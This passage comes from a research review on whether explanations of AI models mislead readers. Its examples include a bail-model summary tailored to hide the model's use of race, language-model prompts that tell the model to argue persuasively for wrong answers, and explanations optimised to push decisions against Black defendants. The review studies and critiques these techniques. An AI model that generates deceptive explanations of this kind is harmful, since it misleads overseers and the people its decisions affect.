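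The size of the main effect is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of students who trusted the model runs from almost 0% to 41% among those who read its actual rules, and from 52% to almost 100% among those who read the tailored summary. The ratio of 9.8 between the two groups depends on a single student who trusted the model after reading its actual rules. If two had, the ratio would be 4.9.

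These calculations account only for chance in how the pages were assigned, not for features of the design that affected every student. The most important of these is probably the feature survey. Before seeing any rules, every student had told the researchers which features a bail model should leave out. They may therefore have looked for race and gender in the rules more keenly than someone who hadn't taken the survey, which would exaggerate the contrast between the pages.

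The experiment also had no group that judged the model without any explanation. The tailored summary led students to trust the model far more than the truth would have, but nobody knows how they would have voted on an unexplained model. They might have trusted it about half the time, or hardly at all.

### What mistake did the students make?

Students given the tailored summary could not have found the model's bias by reading the page more closely, because an honest provider whose model really consisted of those rules would have given them the same page. A reader who has only the page must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and how often that verdict is right depends on how often providers hide something.

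If 10 bail models in 100 use race and all 10 providers hide it, a reader who approves every summary that omits race approves all 100 models and is wrong about 10. If five of those providers are honest instead, the reader approves 95 models and is wrong about 5. Approving such a summary may be a reasonable bet in an ordinary market, but it is a bad one when the provider has something to gain from deception. Nothing in the question suggested to the students that the provider might.

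The students mistakenly took a feature's absence from the explanation as evidence that the model did not use it. The general warning about correlation should have prevented this mistake, but it did not mention that other features can stand in for race, or that somebody might have chosen which features to show.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) explains that first-year law students learn to ask whether a harm would have happened if someone had acted differently. Many employment discrimination cases depend on whether a manager would have treated an employee the same way if the employee's race had been different. That test exposes the bail model's bias in the case of the 25-year-old man above, because changing his race changes his label. But applying the test to the tailored summary wrongly clears the model, because the summary's rules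 don't include race and so label him "not risky" whatever his race.

Another way to assess the students' verdict is to look at outcomes instead of reasons. If the reported fidelity of 98.2% is correct, a court that replaced the model with the tailored summary would treat nearly everyone the same way as before, and the gap between Black and white defendants could narrow by only a few points.

A student who judged the two rule sets by their effects on Black and white defendants should therefore have reached similar verdicts on both, but the actual verdicts were opposite. The students could hardly have judged those effects, since nobody showed them how many people in each group the model labelled risky.

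The bail study asked students about the underlying model, which used race. Many people object to a rule that mentions race but accept one that doesn't, even if the two have almost the same effects. In *Explaining Models* (2019), too, participants often cited the features an algorithm used as their reason for calling it fair or unfair. Judging by features in this way makes the students' answers consistent as judgments of the rules they read, but it is also a reason to reject the underlying model.

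Some students may have believed that the model ignored race, while others may have thought only that any system behaving like the printed rules would be acceptable. A single yes-or-no answer can't distinguish these views, but asking "Does this model use race?" would have. Giving some of the students the two groups' rates would have shown whether outcomes mattered to them. Outcomes may not matter to everyone. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), some participants avoided the more biased of two models, while others ignored bias and chose based on average performance.

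### Does the summary really match the model?

The argument about outcomes depends on the 98.2% figure, which looks surprisingly high given the printed rules. If the 25-year-old is Black, the model classifies him as risky and the summary does not.

The summary can also classify a defendant as risky when the model does not. For example, a white man might rent his home, face a felony charge, and have one earlier arrest, one missed court date and no convictions. The summary classifies him as risky because of the missed court date and the arrest, but the model classifies him as "not risky" because he has no convictions.

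Neither man sounds unusual for a criminal court. Yet if the summary's fidelity is 98.2%, defendants like these two, and all others on whom the rule sets disagree, must together make up less than 2% of cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not break the disagreements down by race, so readers can't tell from the paper who those defendants are.

If the summary matched the model less well than reported, that would not change the students' answers, but it would affect how to interpret them. Students who approved the model would have approved a policy with quite different effects from the one described, and the summary would have misinformed them about outcomes as well as reasons.

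### Students who could question the model

The remaining six students could explore the model with the original version of MUSE, the tool that Lakkaraju and Bastani had adapted to write the misleading summaries. Only one of the six (16.7%) said they would trust the model, close to the 9.1% among students who read its actual rules.

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes MUSE, a tool that builds the outer conditions of its explanations only from features the reader chooses. A reader who asks about race gets one set of rules for African American defendants and another for everyone else. In the bail study, this would have shown that the model used rent and college for one group and criminal history for the other.

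Earlier tests had suggested that such tailored answers are easier to use. Lakkaraju and colleagues asked people questions about a model that diagnoses depression, such as what else would have to be true for a particular patient to count as healthy. People who read one general summary answered 94.5% correctly and took 160 seconds per question. A group of 11 people whose summary highlighted the features in the question answered 98.3% correctly in 78 seconds. But an answer counted as correct if it followed from the rules in the summary, so someone could score 100% on a misleading summary.

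The six students are weak evidence that questioning a model protects a reader. On the reconstructed counts, 1 of the 6 accepted the model, compared with 8 of the 9 who saw the tailored summary (Fisher exact $p$ of about 0.01). But the true share of students who would accept the model after exploring it could be as high as about 64%. It is also unclear how the researchers chose these six.

The test was easy for MUSE because the researchers had built the bail model with their own rule-writing framework. A summary in the same form could therefore capture the model almost exactly, with race already in the outer conditions. A neural network that used race in a more complex way might be harder to summarize with such rules.

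If a reader asks about race, MUSE has to put race in the outer conditions, even for a model that never uses it. The students in the main study rejected almost anything that mentioned race, so some of the five who refused the bail model may have reacted to the word itself and would also have refused a model that ignored race. A careful reader would compare the rules for the two groups and check whether similar people get different labels. To find out whether readers do this, the researchers would have had to let some of them explore a model that ignored race.

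This protection fails if the provider controls the tool. A company that wanted to hide its model's use of race could offer the altered version of MUSE that produced the tailored summary.

### Would judges have answered differently?

Courts decide whether to use a bail model, and a judge with long experience might be harder to mislead than a law student. The closest evidence comes from Yacoby and colleagues, who interviewed eight sitting US state judges with 3 to 26.5 years on the bench. All of them worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial.

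The judges thought aloud while deciding realistic but invented cases. For each case they saw the tool's recommendation and then counterfactual explanations, which showed how the recommendation would change if, for example, the defendant had missed one court date instead of two. At first the judges mistook these for new facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them, because they had to decide about the actual defendant. The second group of four judges received extra training on what the explanations meant and how to use them, but responded the same way.

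Only one judge described using an explanation to evaluate the tool. If one small change greatly altered the recommendation, that judge would want to know why the tool was so sensitive.

The explanations and the task differed from those in the bail study, so the judges' reactions do not show that they would have accepted the tailored summary. They suggest that judicial experience does not make people good at learning about a model from its explanations. Several of the judges paid more attention to the charge and the defendant's record than to the tool's scores. These judges might be less impressed by a misleading summary, but also less likely to notice race in an honest one.

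The study's question about deployment is also not very close to a judge's daily work. With the Public Safety Assessment, local courts, prosecutors and public defenders decide together how scores turn into recommendations. Members of such a group have opposing interests and could ask for more than one page of rules. In the experiment, each student answered alone, had nothing at stake, and could not reply that the page was too little to decide on.

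There appears to be no published replication of the bail experiment or critique of its statistics, so the result still rests on 41 students, or 47 with the six who used MUSE. Later studies have tested related questions on other readers. In the closest of these, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), explanations helped people notice a loan model's bias when the model used gender openly, but not when it used the applicant's university as a proxy. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), the readers who received the most explanatory material were the most likely to rate an unfair model as fair.

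## Can true but irrelevant detail, or fluent text, win trust?

The summary that won over the law students misrepresented the bail model. A provider might also win trust without stating anything false, by surrounding a biased decision with accurate but irrelevant facts. Or it could have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, write a fluent justification for whatever answer it wants people to accept. Researchers tested both approaches between 2024 and 2026, mostly on members of the public, and in both cases readers trusted answers they should not have. Some of these experiments show more clearly than others how much of that trust came from the explanations.

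### Accurate facts around a biased rule

"Trust junk" is a term from earlier research on charts for material that raises trust in a model without any meaningful connection to it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and that everyone else will pass. The data cover about 20,000 US candidates who sat the exam between 1991 and 1997.

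Predicting a pass for every candidate would be more accurate than the model, because 94.8% of candidates passed and the model is right about only 93.7%. The two predictions differ only on Black men, because the model predicts that they fail. The Black men who passed must therefore outnumber those who failed by 1.1% of all candidates, or about 220 people in 20,000, so the model is wrong about most Black men.

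The researchers randomly gave each of 83 online participants one of three displays.

| Display | Participants | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Barest | 28 | Where the model came from, the candidate's profile and the model's prediction |
| Middle | 27 | The same, plus statistics on the model's accuracy |
| Fullest | 28 | The same, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates |

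Every fact was correct, but the researchers chose the facts to mislead. They named the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the "AI system". They reported the 93.7% without the 94.8%. The profiles listed every feature in the data, which suggested that the model used them all. The researchers showed the three similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so readers could not see that the model would fail every Black man among them. They also left out measures, such as feature importance scores, that would have exposed the role of race and gender.

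Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass, then rated the model and the explanations.

| Measure | Fullest display | Other displays |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Share of errors that came from following the model | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 (barest), 20.1 (middle) |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 |
| Rated fairness across races, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 3.9 (barest), 4.8 (middle) |

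The difference in agreement is about one extra candidate in eight. Someone who always copied the model would be right about most candidates in the data, but people with the fullest display also made more of their errors by following it.

The accuracy statistics alone did not significantly raise agreement or trust. The increase appeared only with the charts and similar candidates. Because each display added to the one before, the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from the amount of detail and how much from what the detail suggested. A chart showing a candidate near the bottom of the class, for example, suggests that the model predicted failure because of class rank, even though the model ignored it.

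The evidence on fairness is weaker than the evidence on trust. Correll and colleagues asked four questions about fairness, and the answers differed significantly between displays only for race ($p=0.035$). If the displays made no difference, at least one of four independent questions would still cross the usual 5% threshold about 19% of the time. The race rating also did not keep rising with more detail, since the middle and fullest displays tied. The written comments are consistent with the ratings, though. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the barest display raised a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

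No participant fully worked out the rule. The researchers credited three, one in each group, with a partial understanding, and two of those three named race and family income. Another participant, a law student, called the model unfair, saying that grades, test scores and class rank cannot capture a whole person. This objection did not apply because the model did not use grades.

The participants had little chance of finding the rule from eight cases. Suppose that each profile lists ten yes-or-no traits and that the model fails two of the eight candidates. There are 180 possible rules that fail everyone with a particular combination of two traits (45 pairs, each with four combinations). If the traits were as random as coin tosses, a wrong rule would match all eight predictions with probability

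$$0.25^2\times 0.75^6\approx 0.011$$

so about two of the 179 wrong rules would fit the evidence as well as the right one. People who said that the model had no racial bias were mistaken, but the page in front of them could not have settled the question.

The experiment also had no group that read the actual rule, unlike the bail study, where one group of law students did. It measures how much extra detail raises trust in a model whose rule is already hidden, but not how much trust the provider gained by hiding the rule.

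### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

A provider can use a language model to write a new argument for each decision. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) consider an attacker who changes a system's explanations but not its answers, for instance by tampering with the software that carries text from a financial assistant to the customer's screen. They tested people's responses in four steps.

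1. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions used to test language models, and grouped them by subject and difficulty.
2. They gave a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, one answer to each question, sometimes the wrong one. They told it to assume that the answer was correct and to persuade the reader in 75 to 200 words. Each prompt also set a style, such as step-by-step reasoning with citations in a neutral tone.
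3. Smaller language models checked that each explanation had the right style and estimated how convincing people would find it. The researchers removed those with the lowest scores.
4. They showed each of 205 people 40 questions with the system's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for the rating.

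In about 65% of ratings, people said they had judged by the explanation. In these cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones.

| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings of wrong answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 20% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Trust in AI | 14% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

The near-tie in the first row is easy to over-read because it leaves out people who could tell right answers from wrong ones. People who know the answer tend to judge by that knowledge, so the ratings based on the explanation come largely from people who could not have answered alone. Across all ratings, trust averaged 4.38 for wrong answers and 4.75 for right ones, a modest but statistically clear difference.

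The subject of the question mattered more than the average suggests.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

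People were fairly good at distrusting wrong answers about law, but they trusted wrong answers about medicine more than right ones. Question difficulty had a similar effect. On easy questions, trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones, but on hard questions it was slightly higher for wrong answers (4.72) than for right ones (4.52). When readers can't answer a question themselves, they seem to have only the explanation to judge.

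Fan and colleagues conclude that the most effective explanations imitate an expert, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suits the subject. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse than a neutral tone. The study's ranking of individual combinations is less reliable. The ten least persuasive combinations all used equations or proofs, which the researchers allowed only in mathematics and logic questions. People distrusted wrong answers to those questions anyway, so the low scores may reflect the subject more than the style.

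The experiment had no condition without an explanation, and this limits what it can show about persuasion. The paper's main measure, the "trust miscalibration gap", is

$$\Delta T=\bar T_{\text{wrong answer, persuasive explanation}}-\bar T_{\text{right answer, honest explanation}}$$

A gap near zero could mean that the explanations led people to accept wrong answers. It could also mean that people who didn't know the answer would have trusted a bare "the answer is C" equally whether C was right or wrong. Telling these possibilities apart would require a group that saw answers without explanations.

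Readers also had to find an error, not a bias. A wrong answer about contract law conflicts with facts that some readers know. When a bail model labels a Black defendant high risk because of race, the defendant's record may also support that label, and then no fact about the case contradicts it.

### What explanations add to a bare answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab showed 589 people 20 true or false news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label, "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback.

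*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports 1,192 participants. The difference probably comes from a second group, who rated trivia statements instead of headlines.

| Effect of deceptive feedback (points on the 1–5 scale) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | belief rose by 0.71 | belief fell by 1.72 |
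| Further effect of adding a reason | rose by another 0.32 | fell by another 0.72 |

The reasons therefore made deception more effective, which Fan and colleagues' design could not establish. But the label alone accounts for about 70% of the total shift in each column, so people's willingness to accept an AI system's verdict may explain most of the apparent effect of a persuasive explanation.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and their measure of change probably favours deception. It counts how far each rating moved in either direction, and people who start out roughly right have less room to move toward the truth than away from it. A reader who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point after an honest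 explanation, but down three after a deceptive one.

Deceptive explanations were less effective for false headlines when they contained statements that, even if true, would not have supported the label. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after these explanations than after logically valid deceptive ones. For true headlines the difference was not significant. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, a broader study of deceptive arguments on social issues, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to think aloud as they read. Some distrusted particular statistics but accepted the conclusion because the overall story seemed coherent, so noticing a false detail does not always protect a reader.

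Explanations from language models can also help people when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw explanations from a language model got 72.5%. With explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the system's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. The explanations may have worked so well because LSAT questions contain most of what a reader needs to check an argument.

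*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a smaller benefit on a different task. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice barely changed, at 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them.

The explanations in these experiments also differ from the summaries in the bail study. A justification for an exam answer is an argument about the world, so a reader can test it against the question, other facts or ordinary logic. An explanation of a bail model describes what happens inside the model, which the law students could not check from the page. Skill at spotting weak arguments would help a reader notice a false claim about vaccines, but not that a coherent summary leaves out race.

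### Explanations fitted to the reader

A provider that can measure readers' reactions doesn't have to guess what they find convincing. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained a model of the reader and used it to calculate explanations that would push people towards chosen decisions. The explanations looked like LIME or SHAP output, with a number for each feature. The tasks were predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was politically biased and whether a text was toxic.

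The method has three steps.

1. The researchers collected decisions from people who had seen a case, an AI recommendation and an explanation. For reoffending they used 80 people, who made 15 decisions each.
2. They trained a small neural network to predict each decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right about 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.
3. They started with random numbers as the explanation and adjusted them, a little at a time, until the network predicted that a reader would make the decision they wanted.

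In symbols, they looked for the explanation $e'$ that solves

$$\max_{e'}\;P_H(\text{target decision}\mid x,\,y,\,e')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i e'_i\Bigr)=y$$

Here $P_H$ is the reader model's prediction, $x$ is the case, and $y$ is the AI recommendation, coded as $+1$ or $-1$. The condition requires the sum of the attributions to have the same sign as the recommendation, so that an explanation of "will reoffend" still points towards reoffending. This is the only link between the explanation and the AI model, so the attacker never needs access to that model, and the attributions don't show why it made its recommendation.

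The condition leaves the attacker plenty of freedom. Suppose the AI predicts that two defendants with identical records, one Black and one white, will reoffend, and the attacker wants readers to accept the prediction only for the Black defendant.

| Feature | Attribution shown for the Black defendant | Attribution shown for the white defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier convictions | +0.90 | +0.25 |
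| Aged 48 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Minor charge | 0 | −0.08 |
| Total | +0.80 | +0.02 |

Both totals are positive, so both explanations support the prediction. A reader would probably accept the first and might well overrule the second.

Li and Yin set targets of this kind. In the reoffending task, the target was "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not" for white ones, whatever the AI recommended. New participants then made 15 decisions each with SHAP, LIME or manipulated explanations. Those with manipulated explanations made less fair decisions about income and reoffending, with a larger gap between groups in false positives (such as people wrongly expected to reoffend). In the task on biased texts, the gap in false negatives grew. For toxic texts, the effect on false positives was only marginally significant. Each task had two measures of fairness, and at the usual 5% threshold they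 report a significant effect on one measure in three tasks and on neither in the toxic-text task.

Participants rarely noticed anything odd. Their ratings of transparency and usefulness did not differ significantly between the manipulated explanations and those from SHAP or LIME. The one clear exception was the toxicity task, where participants trusted the AI model more with LIME's explanations than with the manipulated ones. Adding up the numbers in the explanations would not have revealed much either. In the reoffending task, the totals correlated with the AI's predictions at 0.38 for manipulated explanations, 0.40 for LIME and 0.97 for SHAP.

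The same technique can help readers. When Li and Yin set the target to the answer favoured by a combination of human and AI judgment, people became more accurate on three of the four tasks. Participants rated both the helpful and harmful versions much like ordinary explanations, so a reader could not easily tell them apart. In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) describe their own similar earlier work, which uses a model of the user to decide which explanations to show or emphasise.

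A provider can also tell each reader what that reader already thinks. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, first had 167 people make decisions without AI and estimated from these which features each person cared about. They then blended the AI's real criteria with the reader's:

$$e_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{AI}}+\alpha\,e_{\text{reader}}$$

The explanation describes the AI at $\alpha=0$ and reflects the reader's own criteria at $\alpha=1$. If a reader judges income mainly by education but the AI relied on age, a high $\alpha$ puts education at the top of the explanation. The predictions stayed the same at every level of $\alpha$, and each person made ten decisions at each of the five levels.

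At $\alpha=0.75$, people agreed with the AI significantly more often about strangers' incomes and about whether someone would want a second date. For dating, even $\alpha=0.25$ was enough. For reoffending, agreement did not change, but people reported more trust and satisfaction. This does not necessarily conflict with Li and Yin's result on reoffending, because the manipulations differed. Yang and colleagues made every explanation more agreeable, while Li and Yin pushed decisions in opposite directions for Black and white defendants. Alignment might shift decisions about particular groups without changing the overall rate of agreement.

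After the experiment, Yang and colleagues told participants about the adjustment. For high-stakes decisions, where the adjustment had raised their trust without their knowledge, 71.8% objected to it and 95.2% said the system should disclose it.

### From online participants to experts

These studies are larger than the bail experiment, and several measure what people do with individual cases as well as what they say about trust. They also suggest that a provider does not have to hide race to win trust. The bar exam profiles listed race and gender among many other facts, and fewer than half of the participants raised a problem with either. By contrast, almost all the law students rejected a bail model when race appeared in its rules. People evidently react quite differently to race as a fact about a candidate than to race as a reason for a decision, although the two studies used different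 people and questions.

No participant in these experiments had to decide whether to deploy a model, as the students did. Judging eight candidates or 15 defendants is closer to the work of a daily user than to that of an official who approves a system. An official could ask for the model's results on thousands of cases, which none of these participants could do.

The participants were also rarely experts. The study of persuasive explanations comes closest to testing expertise, because it compared people by education.

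| Highest qualification | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 4.63 | 4.37 | 0.26 |
| Some college or associate degree | 4.72 | 4.53 | 0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.93 | 4.40 | 0.53 |
| Master's degree | 4.95 | 4.38 | 0.57 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 4.87 | 4.31 | 0.56 |

People with degrees were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people without degrees. Those with more than a bachelor's did almost no better than those with only a bachelor's, but the last row includes only seven people. The degrees could be in any field, so a lawyer's answers to biology questions counted the same as a biologist's. Fan and colleagues warn that trained professionals may respond differently.

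Confidence in one's own knowledge does not reliably protect against deceptive explanations either. In the MIT study, people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one cause, but participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so a convincing false explanation may have made them feel better informed. Yeo and colleagues found instead that opinions shifted more among people who knew little about the topic.

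Even real expertise might not help much against hidden bias. A judge would probably catch an absurd recommendation sooner than an online participant would, but the judge's skill comes from experience with defendants rather than knowledge of the model.

Participants in Li and Yin's reoffending task also worked under different conditions from professionals, spending under seven minutes on average for a base payment of $1.20. A professional would have more at stake, though not necessarily more time for each case. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 new ventures and products, some with written AI rationales. It found signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional ones.

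## When do readers notice that a model is biased?

A provider may not need to manipulate an explanation, because honest explanations often fail to reveal bias too. The best evidence from professionals is a randomised trial in which 457 hospital clinicians received advice from AI models, including some that were deliberately biased. About half also saw an honest picture of what each model had relied on.

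### Clinicians with honest heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the trial in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states worked through nine cases online. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no help with the first two cases, AI advice on the next six, and advice from a hypothetical colleague on the last.

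The researchers had trained some of the models to make systematic errors. One rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a map from the age-biased model, which highlights signs of age, such as low bone density, and areas outside the lungs. A clinician who knew how to read the map could see that the model was not relying on signs of pneumonia.

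The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level.

| AI model | Change without heat maps (points) | Change with heat maps (points) | Benefit of the heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 | 1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 | 2.2 |

The heat maps offset about a fifth of the loss at most, and the improvement was not statistically significant. They also helped about as much with the standard model as with the biased one. If they had alerted clinicians to the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model.

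*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the opposite mistake when it cites the 9.1-point loss to argue that transparency can be counterproductive. Clinicians who saw no explanations lost more, so the trial shows that the heat maps failed to help, not that they did harm.

Without explanations, most of the damage came from clinicians accepting diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have, which lowered specificity (the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly cleared). To avoid this error, a clinician would have to see that the highlighted area was irrelevant, infer that the model relied on something other than the lungs, and then discount its advice for that patient. The law students in the bail study had an easier task, since they only had to see race in a list of rules and object to it.

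The trial counted correct diagnoses, so it cannot show where in that chain clinicians went wrong. Some may have noticed the odd heat map and still thought pneumonia likely for other reasons. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen explanations they considered obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. The trial was also run online, and its participants were younger than the profession as a whole, so it is uncertain how large the loss in accuracy would be on a hospital ward.

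### Other professionals

Professionals also follow bad advice that wasn't designed to discriminate. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested category for each, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built up trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell further, from 80% to 20%.

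*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in experiments on diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations, some of them from language models, made lay people more inclined to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. The paper also concludes from earlier work that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

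An explanation may add little even when the model's advice is useful. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this study among the more reliable ones.

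In the largest experiment outside medicine, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow a system programmed for fairness as one that was not. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions without eliminating it. The professionals did little to correct the unfair system, so the fairness of their decisions depended heavily on which system they were given. The experiment tested recommendations, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations.

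Seeing the consequences of bad advice may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw AI classifications of patients along with the outcomes of treating or not treating them, and struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The researchers had not told them whether the system had been validated, and suggest that they probably assumed it had. A warning may work better. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which used invented diseases and tissue samples, participants who were warned picked up less of the AI's bias.

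### How the same explanation looks

Designers have to decide how to show the numbers that LIME and SHAP produce. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested how much that choice matters. Their loan model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Only 22 of the 818 participants called themselves experts in machine learning. Each participant saw seven loan scenarios, including a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different decisions.

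About 73 people saw each of six common displays. The displays listed the features in the same order and showed the same contributions, so they differed mainly in design. Higher scores mean better understanding, more perceived bias and more trust.

| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall (stacked arrows) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
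| SHAP force plot (a single divided bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a coloured table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles (a curve for each feature) | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (an if-then rule) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most when they saw ceteris-paribus profiles, which show how the model's answer would change if one feature changed. Readers have to work out for themselves which feature matters most. These profiles were also among the hardest explanations to understand, and readers perceived the least bias in them. Kaufman and colleagues found that people who understood the model better trusted it less, almost entirely because they perceived more bias.

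Three follow-up experiments tested cause and effect. The table gives the results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on perceived bias | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Added explicit numbers to the profiles | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fair one | −0.33 | +0.44 |
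| Kept the biased model but used a busier display in place of a simpler one | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the last two rows, redesigning the chart lowered perceived bias almost as much as removing the bias did. A provider could therefore gain some trust by presenting the true SHAP values in a cluttered chart. The gain is small, though, and far below the gain from the misleading summary in the bail study.

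The measure of perceived bias also has a weakness. It was based on whether participants thought the model included potentially discriminating factors, and some said yes just because sex and age were listed, even when the model was fair. This would make a fair model look more biased than it was and shrink the difference between the models. Trust also depended on self-interest. Participants trusted the model much more ($d=1.26$) when they expected it to lend to them or agreed that it should refuse them, a larger effect than any change of display produced.

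### Naming the proxy

Goyal and colleagues compared open gender bias with bias through a proxy, and also tested whether telling people about the bias helps. Their 350 online participants worked with loan models that favoured men, either by using gender itself or by marking down applicants from women's colleges. Each participant saw five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, so its approval rate for women was two-thirds of the rate for men.

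The researchers then told the participants about the model's bias and had them judge ten more applicants. Some participants also received a chart showing which colleges have mostly female students.

| Information added | Model that used gender | Model that used college |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | More people noticed unfairness, but decisions became less fair | No change in noticing, and decisions became less fair |
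| Statement of bias, no explanations | No significant change | No significant change |
| Statement and college chart, no explanations | Not tested | More people noticed, but decisions were no fairer |
| Statement added to explanations, with or without the chart | No further change in noticing, and more approvals for women | People rated the model less fair, and decisions became fairer |

The first row matters most for the clinicians and the law students. Even when the model used gender openly, people with explanations approved fewer women than people without them. People can notice bias without resisting it. The explanations seem to have given people a reason to agree with the model. For example, when the explanations counted women's colleges against applicants, some participants wrote that the applicant had not gone to a good college.

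Telling people about the bias partly fixed this. It made their decisions fairer only when they also had the explanations, which showed how much the college had counted against a particular applicant. But participants who had both decided no more fairly than those who had started with neither, so telling them mostly undid harm the explanations had caused. One participant agreed with the model even after the warning, because "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

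The statements always came in the second half of the study, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Practice probably doesn't explain all of it, since people who received only a statement of bias had the same practice and did not change.

### A display of the model's bias

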